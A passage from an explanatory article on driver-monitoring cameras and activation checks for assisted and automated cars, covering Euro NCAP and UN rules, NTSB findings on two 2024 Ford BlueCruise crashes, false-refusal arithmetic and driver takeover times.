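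The protocol also requires systems to work when the driver is talking, has a short or long beard, or wears a face mask, which hides the nose and mouth but leaves the eyes visible. They may stop working, with a notice, when a hat, a long fringe or heavy eyelash make-up covers the eyes, or when the driver rests one hand at the top of the wheel. The protocol sets no requirements for how systems perform while the driver is eating, laughing, singing, smoking or rubbing their eyes, but makers must describe what happens.

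A system that cannot track the driver's eyes can sometimes still measure head pose. It then detects drivers who turn their heads to look away but misses those who move only their eyes, which the protocol calls a degraded state. For example, a driver in sunglasses who keeps her head still can look at a phone indefinitely without the system detecting it.

The camera can monitor a driver in the dark because it has its own infrared lamps. Systems must work from 1 lux, roughly the end of twilight, to 100,000 lux, which is direct sun. Strong sunlight may well be harder to handle than darkness, because its infrared light can drown out the lamps and cast hard shadows across the driver's face.

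Skin tone should matter less in infrared images than in ordinary photographs, because melanin absorbs less light at infrared wavelengths. It may still matter if the software learned to place facial landmarks from too narrow a range of faces. Euro NCAP requires systems to function for all six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, from palest to darkest, and for ages from about 16 to 80. Makers supply the evidence in a dossier. However, a system could function for every group and still produce three times as many false refusals for one as for another. A careful maker would count errors separately for each skin type, eye shape and age group, because an average over all drivers can hide poor performance for some of them.

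When the camera cannot find the driver's eyes, the software cannot tell whether the driver is attentive, so it needs a third label, "unknown", alongside "attentive" and "inattentive". If it labeled these drivers attentive, people could bypass the check by covering the camera. Labeling them inattentive could stop the vehicle from operating for attentive drivers whose hats hide their eyes.

### A timer that never runs out

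How software adds up glances can matter as much as the camera's accuracy. Suppose a driver reading messages repeatedly looks away for 2.5 seconds, then ahead for 0.5 seconds.

A timer set to three seconds starts when a driver's eyes leave the road and resets when she looks up. If she repeatedly looks away for 2.5 seconds and back for half a second, the timer never goes off, although she is looking away 83% of the time.

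A cumulative counter adds the glances together. Each of her glances adds 2.5 seconds, so the total reaches 10 seconds and the counter fires at the end of her fourth glance, 11.5 seconds after the start. At 110 km/h, she has travelled about 350 metres by then.

A counter also needs a rule for when to reset, or an attentive driver's mirror checks would eventually set it off. The NTSB describes the Euro NCAP rule as a reset after two seconds of looking at the road. This leaves a smaller loophole, because a driver who repeatedly looks away for 2.5 seconds and then ahead for two resets the counter every time. Neither the counter nor the three-second timer goes off, although she is looking away 56% of the time. That may be a tolerable compromise, since two seconds is long enough to notice a stopped car and begin to react, while half a second probably isn't.

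### The BlueCruise crashes

Ford's BlueCruise used a simple timer to measure attention. In the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, the first reminder came after the driver had looked away continuously for five seconds, and looking at the road for 0.2 seconds was normally enough to reset the timer.

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 24 February 2024, one of them, a Ford, was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) in a 70 mph zone on Interstate 10 in San Antonio. A Honda CR-V was stopped in its lane. The road was straight, lit and dry, and the Honda was visible from 1,300 feet (400 metres) away, or about 12 seconds at that speed. Another driver had avoided it shortly before with a fairly quick lane change. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered before the crash, which killed the Honda's driver.

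The monitoring system recorded the Ford driver's last five seconds. He looked at the central screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1 second, and the road for the final 0.2. He was following directions to a charging station. Throughout, the software labelled him attentive, with medium to high confidence, and issued no reminder. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

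He had received reminders 29 and 8 seconds before the impact, each after looking away for at least five seconds. Those two looks add up to at least ten seconds within thirty, so a cumulative counter would have reached its limit by the second reminder, unless he had looked ahead for two seconds in between. It would not have warned him earlier than Ford's timer did. A stricter reset rule might have helped more. The car classified him as attentive again after a brief glance at the road, about 270 metres before the impact. If the reminder had continued until he had watched the road for two full seconds, he would have had a much better chance of noticing the Honda.

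The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Ford Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph (117 km/h) in a work zone with a limit of 45 mph (72 km/h). The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius, who were getting out of or standing beside their cars, both died. The Mach-E's driver, aged 23, had minor injuries. A hospital test three and a half hours later measured 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre of her blood serum, and a separate blood test found the active compound in cannabis. Pennsylvania's legal limit for drivers is 0.08 in whole blood, and serum readings usually run somewhat higher.

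For the last five seconds before the crash, the software recorded the driver's gaze as on the windscreen and labelled her attentive with high confidence. The only photograph it saved, taken two seconds before the crash, shows her upright with both eyes open. At the top edge of the picture, her left hand is holding a dark object with a straight bottom.

Investigators suspected that the driver had been looking at a phone, and in November 2024 they tested this in a parked Mach-E at a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan. They seated a man so that the camera's view of him matched the photograph and had him hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When he looked at the phone, whether he held it upright or sideways, the software recorded that he was looking at the windscreen. The software was otherwise accurate, and was nearly always right when he looked at markers just below the windscreen.

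The fault was therefore mostly geometric. The phone lay on the line between the driver's eyes and the road, and the direction of his gaze did not show how far away he was looking. Eyes turn inward to focus on something close, so in principle their angles reveal the distance. But for a phone half a metre away, each eye turns only about 3.6 degrees, less than the camera's maximum error of 4.1. A camera mounted on the steering column also points at the face from below, so it cannot record an object held above the wheel. A second camera, placed higher, could record the phone.

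The test shows she could have used a phone without a reminder, but it does not prove that she did. The man was three inches taller than her, and investigators never obtained her phone. Her records show a five-second call nine minutes before the crash, and the NTSB describes phone use as likely.

A car built to the 2026 Euro NCAP protocol might not have caught her. The protocol tests for phones on the left and right of the upper steering wheel and for phones held in front of the windscreen, but the windscreen tests exclude the area straight ahead of the driver. In the photograph, her hands were at about eleven and one o'clock, with the object apparently between them.

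The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, likely by the navigation display, which stemmed from overreliance on the automation. It listed as contributing factors the car's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane, which may have resulted from its driver's drunkenness. In Philadelphia, it blamed the driver's alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. It listed her speed and Ford's failure to link its speed-limiting system properly with BlueCruise as contributing factors.

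Neither statement names the monitoring system as a cause, but the NTSB criticises it separately in its findings. It is impossible to tell from two crashes how many others the same camera prevented. The investigators regard gaze tracking as an improvement on torque sensing alone, and the IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports had rated BlueCruise favourably against its rivals.

Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow, above 65 mph, for a vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. The owner's manual did not mention this, so drivers may not have realised how much the system depended on them. Ford told investigators that the design was meant to avoid braking for signs and bridges that the sensors might mistake for stopped cars, and that its approach was consistent with the industry's. It also said that it would not expect current automatic braking systems to recognise a stationary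 car with enough confidence at such speeds and at night. In Philadelphia, the Ford's sensors first registered the Elantra as a stationary object 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of zero out of five. On the reset rule, Ford pointed out that drivers sometimes have to look ahead for longer, for instance after looking at the floor, but said that such cases are unusual.

The NTSB recommended that Ford change the driver monitoring in its new vehicles to warn about short glances that add up over time, distinguish a look at the road from a look at an object between the driver and the road, and time alerts to minimize the time drivers spend looking away from the road. It also asked NHTSA to require the same of all new cars with Level 2 systems. The recommendation to Ford does not cover cars it has already sold.

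NHTSA has been studying driver monitoring and presented some early results in November 2025, but the United States still has no performance standard for it. The NTSB wants cars to record each time the automation refuses to engage. Investigators could use these records to learn how often refusals happen, and perhaps how many are false.

### Estimating readiness from several cameras

A single camera can miss a phone, a hand or a twisted body, so some researchers combine several. They usually want to estimate whether a Level 3 user could take over now, a more ambitious aim than detecting distraction. *Driver-Net* (Rezaei and Azarmi, 2025) used three cameras in a driving simulator at the University of Leeds. One faced the driver, one filmed her posture from the passenger side, and one filmed her hands from over her shoulder.

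Researchers recruited 30 licensed drivers, who drove by hand and also let the car drive while they used a tablet. The researchers selected 540 moments from the recordings, each filmed from three angles, which made 1,620 clips of 10 to 25 seconds. Two expert reviewers labelled the driver "ready" or "not ready" at the end of each clip, about two seconds after a takeover request.

The model analyzes the last 1.6 seconds of video. One part processes the video directly, while another uses the head angles, joint positions and hand locations that separate programs extract. A final stage combines the two to produce a result. The calculation takes 22 to 62 milliseconds, depending on the version, which is fast enough for use in a car.

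Combining signals improved accuracy. Posture alone gave the right label 71.1% of the time, hands alone 69.3% and head angles alone 43.2%, which is worse than a coin toss. All three together reached 86.9%, and adding the direct video raised this to 95.1%. The poor result for head angles suggests that head pose may be an unreliable fallback when sunglasses hide the eyes, although readiness to take over depends on more than where the driver is looking.

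Rezaei and Azarmi claim an accuracy of 95.8%, but their detailed results give 95.1% on a separate test set and 95.4% in cross-validation, where they trained the model on four fifths of the data, tested it on the remaining fifth and rotated the parts. The test set was oddly unbalanced. If half of the 1,222 training clips were labelled "ready", as they report, then only about 41 of the 398 test clips were, and a program that always answered "not ready" would have scored 90%. The cross-validation result is more convincing, because the same program would score only 60% on the full set.

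Other limits are harder to correct for. Each driver contributed 18 moments on average, and the researchers do not report keeping any driver out of the training data. The model may have learned how these 30 people look when they are ready, and it could do worse with a stranger. The labels are also two reviewers' opinions, which nobody checked against how well the drivers then drove. That is a serious gap, because the Gothenburg drivers who crashed would have looked ready to most reviewers. Rezaei and Azarmi acknowledge that a simulator cannot reproduce the variety of real roads, and suggest road trials with a wider range of people.

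Even a monitor that really was 95% accurate would give many false warnings, because most drivers are attentive most of the time. Suppose it makes 1,000 checks, 20 of them on inattentive drivers, and judges 95% of each group correctly. It catches 19 of the 20 inattentive drivers but also flags 49 of the 980 attentive ones, so only 19 of its 68 warnings, or 28%, are correct. Engineers call the share of inattentive drivers it catches (here 95%) recall, and the share of its warnings that are correct (here 28%) precision. Making the monitor stricter usually raises recall but lowers precision.

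DiMatteo and colleagues found that most researchers treat false alarms and missed detections as equally bad. They argue that the balance should depend on how people respond to being warned. If drivers start to ignore frequent reminders, false alarms are also dangerous. If designers can find reminders that keep working however often they sound, as the researchers believe aviation may have done for pilots, it makes sense to accept many false alarms to miss fewer sleeping drivers. The harm from an error also depends on when it happens. A false alarm during a trip gives an attentive driver a needless reminder, but one at the engagement gate stops her from using the automation.

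## Checking the driver before the automation switches on

An engagement gate checks the driver when they ask for the automation, and it can use only what the sensors have measured by then. Shu (2026) reports in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* that every new car sold in the European Union must now have a system that warns distracted drivers, which will make cabin cameras and similar sensors common there. A maker that already has to fit a camera can build the gate mostly in software. It then has to decide which conditions to check, how strict to be, and what happens when a driver fails.

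### The steps of the gate

It makes sense to start with the conditions that change slowly and leave the driver's own action until last.

The car first checks that someone is in the driver's seat with the belt fastened. A bag behind a fastened belt can pass that test, so the camera also has to find the driver's face and eyes and track them steadily for several seconds. If the camera finds the face only briefly, the automation can switch on and then drop out, as some owners of General Motors (GM) cars discovered. In a service bulletin, GM describes cars in which Super Cruise, its hands-free system, came on for only a few seconds. The light bar on the steering wheel, which glows green while the automation is steering, then flashed green and red, and the driver got a message to take control. GM suspected that the camera could not detect the driver's face clearly. An early dropout is worse than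 a refusal, because by then the driver may have let go of the wheel.

The next check is gaze, and two seconds of looking at the road, the same as for resetting a distraction counter, is a reasonable minimum. Choosing which two seconds to check is harder. According to OnStar's *Super Cruise*, a guide from GM's connected-services business, the driver sets the cruise control, waits for a white symbol on the driver's display, presses a button on the wheel and gets a green light. A careful driver therefore looks down just as she asks for the automation. Checking her gaze at the moment she presses the button would refuse people who look at the display and admit people who press without looking down. The software can instead judge the few seconds before she looked down, or wait until she looks up again.

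The car also has to be within its operating limits. For Super Cruise, Cadillac says the road must be compatible, the lane markings clearly visible and the sensors uncovered, and the camera must detect that the driver is paying attention.

Emergency braking should be on, because it may be the only protection left if both the automation and the driver miss something. According to the owner's manual for the 2018 Cadillac CT6, drivers could not use Super Cruise if they had switched off automatic braking. GM seems to have softened this approach since. According to GMC's *Super Cruise*, switching the system on can also switch on forward collision alerts and blind-zone warnings, which turn off again when the driver turns Super Cruise off. This design is better, because refusing the driver achieves nothing if the car can correct the condition itself.

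The driver's deliberate action comes last. It has to be hard to perform by accident, and the car has to confirm it clearly, so that nobody lets go of the wheel thinking the automation is on when it isn't.

### What the UN regulations require

Under both Regulation 157 and Regulation 171, the automation is off each time the driver starts the car, except when the engine restarts by itself at a traffic light, and it comes on only after a deliberate action. Their other requirements for the driver differ because Regulation 157 covers Level 3 automation and Regulation 171 covers Level 2.

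In the fourth set of amendments to Regulation 157, UNECE, the UN economic commission that publishes both regulations, lists seven conditions for switching the system on. The driver must be seated, belted and "available" to take over. The system must have no fault that affects its safety or function, must have passed a self-check, and must have a working data recorder. The weather and the road must allow operation. Pedestrians and cyclists must be banned from the road, and opposing traffic must be physically separated.

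Under Regulation 157, a driver counts as "available" only if at least two separate signs have each shown, within the last 30 seconds, that she could take over. Examples are blinking, eye closure, a conscious movement of the head or body, and use of a control that only the driver can reach. None of these requires looking at the road, which suits a level of automation at which the driver may look away. A driver who has just been steering by hand passes easily, since her steering can supply one sign and her blinking the other. The test at the end of automated driving is harder. If the driver takes the wheel in response to a takeover request, the system may switch off only once it has confirmed that she is attentive, from her gaze on the road or the mirrors or from her head movement.

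The 2024 text of UNECE Regulation 171 sets five conditions for switching the system on. The driver must be seated and belted, the car must be able to monitor the driver for disengagement, the system must not have detected a safety-related failure, it must not have detected that it is outside its limits, and emergency systems such as automatic braking must be working.

The monitoring condition requires only that the monitor is working, so a driver could press the button while reading a message and still get the automation. She would then get a reminder once she had looked away for five seconds. The automation could not begin a manoeuvre such as a lane change while it detected that she was disengaged. Makers may add stricter conditions, as GM does.

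Regulation 171 also distinguishes "on" from "active". The driver switches the system on, but it may then wait in stand-by until all its conditions hold. The regulation does not require a second press before the system starts to steer. A driver could press the button on a slip road, forget about it, and have the car take over the steering a minute later. The system has to display the change of status, but a cautious maker would also let the request expire after a few seconds.

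| Condition | Regulation 157 (Level 3) | Regulation 171, 2024 text (Level 2) | Super Cruise (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat and belt | Driver seated and belted | Driver seated and belted | GM instructs drivers to stay seated and belted |
| Driver's state | Two separate signs of availability in the last 30 seconds | The car can monitor her for disengagement | Camera detects attention to the road |
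| Road and weather | Separated road without pedestrians or cyclists; conditions allow operation | The system has not detected that it is outside its limits | Compatible road with clear lane markings |
| Faults | No relevant failure, self-check passed, data recorder working | No safety-related failure detected | Sensors uncovered and undamaged |
| Emergency braking | Part of the automation itself | Working | On (2018 manual) |
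| Driver's action | Deliberate action | Deliberate action to go from off to on | Button press |

In January 2026 a UN working party adopted a draft revision of Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems, with new driver-monitoring provisions, according to its minutes from UNECE. The revision permits hands-off driving on motorways and lets the car overtake without the driver's confirmation, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by ETSC, a European road safety group that opposes the change. Norway's delegate welcomed the improved monitoring but worried that the new features bring assisted cars too close to automated ones. As the car does more, an activation condition that checks only whether the monitor works becomes harder to defend.

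Euro NCAP's *Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) gives carmakers a commercial incentive to check the driver monitor before assisted driving starts. A car earns points for detecting distraction only if it prevents the driver from switching on assisted driving while the monitor is completely blocked or broken. If the driver has turned the monitor off, switching on assisted driving must turn it back on.

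None of these documents requires a car to refuse the woman in sunglasses. With her eyes hidden but her head visible, Euro NCAP would class the monitor as degraded rather than non-functional, and Regulation 171 lets a car use head posture when it can't determine gaze. Her car's maker chose a stricter rule. The UN regulations don't limit how strict a maker can be. Regulation 157 allows a system to deem the driver unavailable at any time, so a car could refuse half of all attentive drivers without breaching it.

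### What a car can establish before it moves

A parked car can check whether the driver's seat is occupied, the belt is fastened and a face is present, but it can't measure much else. In a self-check that Regulation 157 gives as an example, the sensors should have detected an object as far away as their declared range at least once since the start, which a car facing a garage wall cannot do.

Measuring the driver's state takes longer than checking the seat or belt. Euro NCAP allows a minute of driving before monitoring begins, which is about 170 metres at 10 km/h, the lowest qualifying speed. It allows ten minutes for detecting impairment, which is more than 8 km at 50 km/h and about 18 km at 110 km/h. A car can't require this drowsiness measurement before it moves, because it has to be driving to take it. It can therefore base a refusal to move on the seat, belt, face and perhaps breath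 alcohol. The same limit applies to laws that require impairment detection.

A car has better evidence for refusing to switch on the automation than for judging the driver later, because she has usually been steering for a while before she presses the button. Drowsiness estimates based on steering work only while a person steers, so the car can't collect this evidence once the automation is on.

If the driver asks for the automation after three minutes, the car could make her wait the full ten minutes that the drowsiness estimate needs, which is 40% of a 25-minute motorway commute. Or it could engage at once and ignore drowsiness until the estimate is ready. A better compromise may be to engage provisionally, with quicker reminders and perhaps no hands-free driving until the ten minutes are up. The car could also store each driver's normal eyelid opening and blink rate from earlier trips,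 which would shorten the calibration but wouldn't show how well she slept last night.

### Consent screens, lessons and driving scores

Drivers must meet some conditions well before they engage the automation. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page tells owners to enable the system from a touchscreen menu and read through the user agreements, which record that the driver accepts responsibility. They can then engage it at any speed below 85 mph (137 km/h). In the Model Y manual, Tesla describes the cabin camera as monitoring the driver's attentiveness while the system is engaged, with escalating warnings.

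GM's *Hands-Free, Eyes On* advises new users to read the manual, ask the dealer for a demonstration, and try the system first on compatible roads with little traffic. This is good advice, but drivers don't have to follow it.

The official rules also concentrate on supplying information. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to provide free, non-technical material on what the system can and can't do, how it detects disengagement and how to override it, and forbids them from misleading customers about its level of automation. Of the 100 points Euro NCAP awards for driver engagement, a car can earn three for a quick-start guide, two more if the guide can play as a tutorial on the car's screen, and ten for a name that includes a word such as "assist". When the UN adopted rules for fully automated cars in June 2026, the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed their requirement for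 user guidance. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* argues that proving a car can drive is different from ensuring ordinary drivers know how to operate it.

Reading a consent screen may not help much. Most of the Gothenburg drivers who crashed had expected the car to act even though the researchers had warned them, and a screen where the driver taps "accept" gives less instruction than they received.

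A test that the driver has to pass might help if it asks about behaviour that would surprise her. Drivers of the Ford cars that crashed in 2024 would have benefited from being asked whether the car would brake for a stopped vehicle when travelling at 70 mph. However, they could not have found the answer in Ford's manual. Writing the test would at least force a manufacturer to list the failures it expects drivers to catch. But a driver who answers correctly in a car park may still react slowly after half an hour of smooth driving.

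Any such condition also has to apply to each driver. If the owner accepts the agreement once for the car, her husband, a friend who borrows it and the next buyer may never read it. The car could record the lesson in a driver profile and recognise each driver by phone, key or face. But family members share phones and keys, and face recognition requires the car to store facial data, which some drivers will dislike.

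Driving scores can be used to limit access to automation based on how people drive. In 2021 Tesla first offered its city-driving software to owners with the highest scores on a measure that combined hard braking, sharp turning, close following, collision warnings and forced disengagements of its older system. About a year later it opened the software to any buyer in North America who asked. Giving a new and error-prone system to careful drivers first is a sensible way to run a trial. A score works less well as a permanent requirement, because most of it measures how someone drives by hand, and a gentle driver may still be poor at supervising automation. The score can also make driving less safe if a driver hesitates to brake hard when she should, in order to protect her score.

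Strikes suspend access after a driver repeatedly ignores alerts. They are a more direct measure of attentiveness because they are based on how the driver behaves while supervising the automation. They overlap with the lockout.

### What a driverless taxi asks of its passengers

Cars that need no driver don't need to check for one, and the European Commission's approval rules for fully automated vehicles state that driver availability monitoring should not apply to them. The UN has since made a similar distinction in rules adopted in June, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, the rules separate features that need a fallback user from features that don't. If a feature needs one, the car must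 verify that the user is ready before it hands over control, and must bring itself to a safe state if nobody responds.

Robotaxis do have start conditions. A Waymo passenger typically unlocks the car from a phone, gets in, closes the doors, fastens the belt and presses a start button on the screen or in the app. The belt protects her in a crash, whether a person or a computer is driving, and the closed doors protect her and anyone beside the car. By pressing the button, she signals that she has loaded her luggage and is ready to go, which sensors can't easily detect.

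False refusals still happen. The car can mistake a shopping bag on the back seat for an unbelted passenger, and an injured person may be unable to wear a belt. A blind passenger needs a start control that she can find by touch or operate by voice. The simplest remedy is probably to have staff who can speak to the passenger and release the car remotely, if they answer quickly at any hour.

A privately owned Level 4 car with a steering wheel also needs to check a passenger who asks to drive. Regulation 157's attentiveness test at the end of automated driving is a useful starting point, but a drunk person can still look at the road and hold the wheel. Refusing to let the passenger drive has little downside, since the car can keep driving itself.

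### How often a gate would refuse the wrong person

Suppose drivers try to switch on the automation 1,000 times and are inattentive in 50 of those attempts. If the check refuses 95% of the inattentive attempts and 2% of the attentive ones, it refuses about 48 inattentive attempts and allows two or three. It also refuses 19 attentive attempts, so 29% of its 67 or so refusals are wrong.

If drivers are inattentive in only 1% of attempts, the same gate catches nine or ten of them and refuses about 20 attentive drivers, so two refusals in three are wrong. In general, if p is the share of inattentive attempts, r the share of those that the gate catches and f the share of attentive drivers that it refuses, the share of refusals that are wrong is

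f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + rp].

With these error rates, half of all refusals are wrong when p is about 2%. The lower figure for p may well be more realistic, because a driver who presses the button is awake and has just thought about the automation, so she is more likely to be attentive then than half an hour later. For only one in ten refusals to be wrong at p = 1%, the maker would have to cut f from 2% to about 0.1%.

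A driver who tries to switch on the automation four times a day makes 1,460 attempts a year. If she is attentive in 95% of them and the system wrongly refuses 2% of those, she gets about 28 false refusals a year, or one every 13 days.

She might tolerate that if each attempt were independent, because a second press would succeed 98% of the time and she would get two false refusals in a row only about once every two years. But the causes of errors, such as sunglasses, a low sun or an unusual seating position, will still be there two seconds later. The same 2% average could come from one driver in 50 whom the camera never recognises, while the other 49 never have a problem. GM's service bulletin seems to describe something like this. In the affected cars, Super Cruise had most likely never worked correctly from new, however attentive the driver was, and the most common complaint was a message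 that it was unavailable. Another possible cause, according to GM TechLink's *Super Cruise Disengages or is Unavailable*, is failed LEDs in the steering wheel, which are fixed by replacing the wheel.

Measured rates to compare with this arithmetic are hard to find, and no carmaker appears to have published its false-refusal rate. Euro NCAP makes manufacturers report a true-positive rate for each driver state their systems detect, but a system that labelled every driver inattentive would score 100% on that measure. The missing figure is specificity, the share of attentive drivers whom the system correctly passes, which is 98% in the example. In UN discussions on drowsiness warnings, the European parts suppliers' association CLEPA saw no need to add specificity or precision to the metrics, according to the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. Drowsiness warnings do not stop the automation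 from switching on, and an unnecessary warning is less of a problem than a refusal. But the same camera is often used for both the warnings and the check before the automation switches on, and without these figures a buyer or an assessor cannot work out how often the system will be wrong.

The arithmetic also overstates what a gate achieves when it correctly refuses a driver. If the car refuses a driver because she was reading a message, she can look up for two seconds and press again. The automation will then switch on, as it should, but she may return to the message a minute later. So the gate removes few distracted drivers from the road. It is better at establishing, before the car relies on the monitor, that the monitor can track the driver in the current light and with any glasses she is wearing.

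### When a refusal is worth its cost

An attention check that is wrong two times in three can still be useful, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let F be the harm from refusing an attentive driver and M the harm from letting an inattentive one use the automation. It is better to refuse when the probability that the driver is inattentive exceeds F / (F + M).

At Level 2, F is some minutes of steering by hand and M is an added risk of a crash. If M is 49 times F, the threshold is 2%. In the example where two refusals in three are wrong, a refused driver still has a 32% chance of being inattentive, which is above the threshold, so the refusal is justified. If the car instead refuses to move at all, leaving people stranded, and this makes F as large as M, the threshold rises to 50% and the same refusal is a mistake. In a driverless taxi, admitting an inattentive passenger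 does no harm, so M is zero and the car should never refuse for that reason.

These ratios are invented, and they leave out how drivers react. A driver who is wrongly refused every two weeks may stop using the automation or look for a way to defeat the check. Americans disliked the 1974 cars that would not start until seat belts were fastened so much that Congress soon barred regulators from requiring the feature.

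The calculation also assumes that an inattentive person drives better by hand. This is probably true for someone distracted by a phone, because she has to look up when the car starts to drift. It is less certain for a sleepy driver. The tired drivers who did better than the supervisors in Saxby's simulator study were still awake. If a driver is about to nod off, refusing to switch on the automation means it can't keep the car in its lane.

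Drunk drivers are a harder case still, because a car that refuses to switch on its automation leaves them driving by hand. In Philadelphia, an alcohol check could have kept the Mach-E's driver from using BlueCruise, but she could still have driven along the same motorway.

If the driver fails the attention check, the car should withhold its comfort features but keep its emergency features on, including automatic braking, lane departure warnings and a function that stops the car if the driver becomes unresponsive. It should also suggest a break if it has strong evidence that the driver is drowsy.

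### Overrides and messages

In any car with a steering wheel, the driver should be able to drive by hand immediately, without going through a menu. She should not be able to override the check and drive hands-free when the monitor can't track her, because anyone who wanted to misuse the system would use the override every time.

Intermediate options are more useful. When the camera finds the driver's head but not her eyes, the car could offer assisted steering with her hands on the wheel, or cruise control alone. She could not use every hands-on mode, though. For GM's Hands-On Steering Assist, GMC requires the system to detect attention to the road, a buckled belt, painted lane markings and hands on the wheel. A carmaker could relax the gaze condition for a mode that requires more hand contact with the wheel, but only modestly, since holding the wheel did not protect the Gothenburg drivers.

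A car that refuses to move needs a usable override, such as a limited number of recorded emergency trips at reduced speed. In a car without a steering wheel, only a remote operator can provide that override.

The UN rules set a low standard for messages. Regulation 157 requires the car to show visually that it has denied activation. Regulation 171 requires it to notify the driver of a fault that makes the system unavailable. A driver who sees only "Super Cruise Unavailable" can't tell whether the cause is the road, the weather, a fault or her hat. Some of the cars in GM's bulletin displayed "Can't See Face Clearly", which is much better because she can adjust her seat or take off her glasses.

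A good message gives the cause, the remedy and what still works, for example: "Camera can't find your eyes. Remove sunglasses or keep steering. Emergency braking is on." It should blame inattention only if the car has evidence of it. Where possible, it should appear before the driver presses anything, so that she doesn't loosen her grip expecting the automation to switch on. Super Cruise's white symbol similarly shows in advance that the system is ready. Because reading the message takes her eyes off the road, the car should show only a few words close to her line of sight and leave any longer explanation until she has parked.

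## Warning early enough for someone to act

Once the automation is driving, a warning helps only if it leaves the driver enough time to deal with the problem. The car can estimate how much time is left from its sensors and map. The time the driver needs is harder to predict, and researchers have measured times from under a second to almost half a minute.

### Estimating how soon trouble will come

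The most common measure of danger is time to collision, which is the gap to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. By this measure, the Gothenburg drivers had about three seconds.

Time to collision assumes that nobody changes speed. If a car follows another at 108 km/h with a gap of 20 metres, the gap isn't closing, so the time to collision is infinite. But if the car in front brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower does nothing, they collide in about 2.6 seconds. A useful warning system therefore has to predict what other drivers might do, and its predictions become less certain the further ahead they reach.

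The inverse of time to collision is a measure of looming, the rate at which an object grows in a driver's view. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, used it to study 364 drivers on real roads. They worked out how people brake after taking over from driver assistance, then simulated a second of human driving from moments when the assistance was in control and the car was closing on the one ahead. When looming grew more in the real car than in the simulation, the assistance was more likely to be switched off soon afterwards. A car could make the same comparison as it drives and treat a growing difference as a sign that it is handling the situation badly. However, this finding is an association, and nobody yet knows how many false alarms such a warning would give.

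Other dangers arise when the car reaches its operating limits. The car can use its map to work out when it will reach the end of a permitted motorway. Weather is harder to forecast, because rain can become too heavy within a few hundred metres. Traffic can also end Level 3 driving. Honda's system, which works only in congestion, may ask the driver to take over once traffic speeds up to around 50 km/h, according to Hua and colleagues.

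Sensors can also lose range while the car drives. Software can look for signs of this, such as low image contrast, lane markings that vanish sooner than usual, or disagreement between camera and radar. A camera may record few objects both in thick fog and on an empty road, so the car should treat the loss of range itself as the danger. By the time an object appears, it may be too late to stop. If fog cuts detection to 50 metres, a car that needs one second to react and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in time only from about 69 km/h or less. At 110 km/h it would reach the object in 1.6 seconds.

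Some researchers train a separate model to predict when the driving software will fail. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018), an early example, compared a driving model's output with what human drivers had done in the same scenes, scored the differences as failures, and trained a model to predict them from the scene. This approach can catch problems nobody listed in advance, such as a type of junction that the software handles badly.

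Such models are hard to use because failures are rare. Suppose a car needs an unexpected takeover once every ten hours. Ten hours contain about 5,100 seven-second periods, and only one of them comes just before the takeover. A model that judges 85% of both kinds of period correctly would probably flag that one, but it would also flag about 770 of the others, more than one false alarm a minute. For half of its alarms to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one ordinary period in 6,000. Accuracy on a test in which half of the examples are failures is therefore a poor guide to how the model would behave in a car.

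### Motorway exits and sudden obstacles

Under Regulation 157, a car must request a takeover early enough before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, that it can stop before the event if nobody responds. For an unplanned event, the car must issue the request when it detects the problem. Hua and colleagues report that the driver must have at least 10 seconds to take over in either case. Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10 seconds.

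At 130 km/h, the top speed the regulation permits, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. If nobody responds and the car then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 163 metres to stop, or 524 metres in all. The car can easily give enough warning of an exit, because a message two kilometres beforehand gives the driver 55 seconds.

At high speed, a car may not detect an unexpected obstacle 10 seconds before reaching it. Tesla has advertised a range of up to 250 metres for its cameras, and makers of long-range radar and lidar usually quote 200 to 300 metres. Even with a range of 300 metres, a car at 130 km/h would reach a stationary object in 8.3 seconds. Those ranges also assume good conditions, and detecting an object is easier than recognising it as a stopped car. At 60 km/h, however, a car travels only 167 metres in 10 seconds, which may be one reason why the first Level 3 systems worked only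 in slow traffic.

A Level 3 car at motorway speed cannot rely on a person who has been reading to avoid a sudden obstacle. It has to brake or steer around the obstacle itself, and the takeover request can cover only what happens afterwards. If a maker's safety argument depends on the user avoiding an object that the car detects 200 metres ahead, the car is actually Level 2.

The table converts some times from the research below into distances.

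| Time | What it represents | At 60 km/h | At 110 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s | Average takeover time across studies | 45 m | 83 m | 98 m |
| 7 s | Margin that many experiments use | 117 m | 214 m | 253 m |
| 10 s | Minimum under Regulation 157 | 167 m | 306 m | 361 m |
| 25.7 s | Slowest takeover in a study without time pressure | 428 m | 785 m | 928 m |

### How long people take to respond

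Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. The largest set of measurements comes from a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues of 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) used the same data and found only one value above 8.7 seconds.

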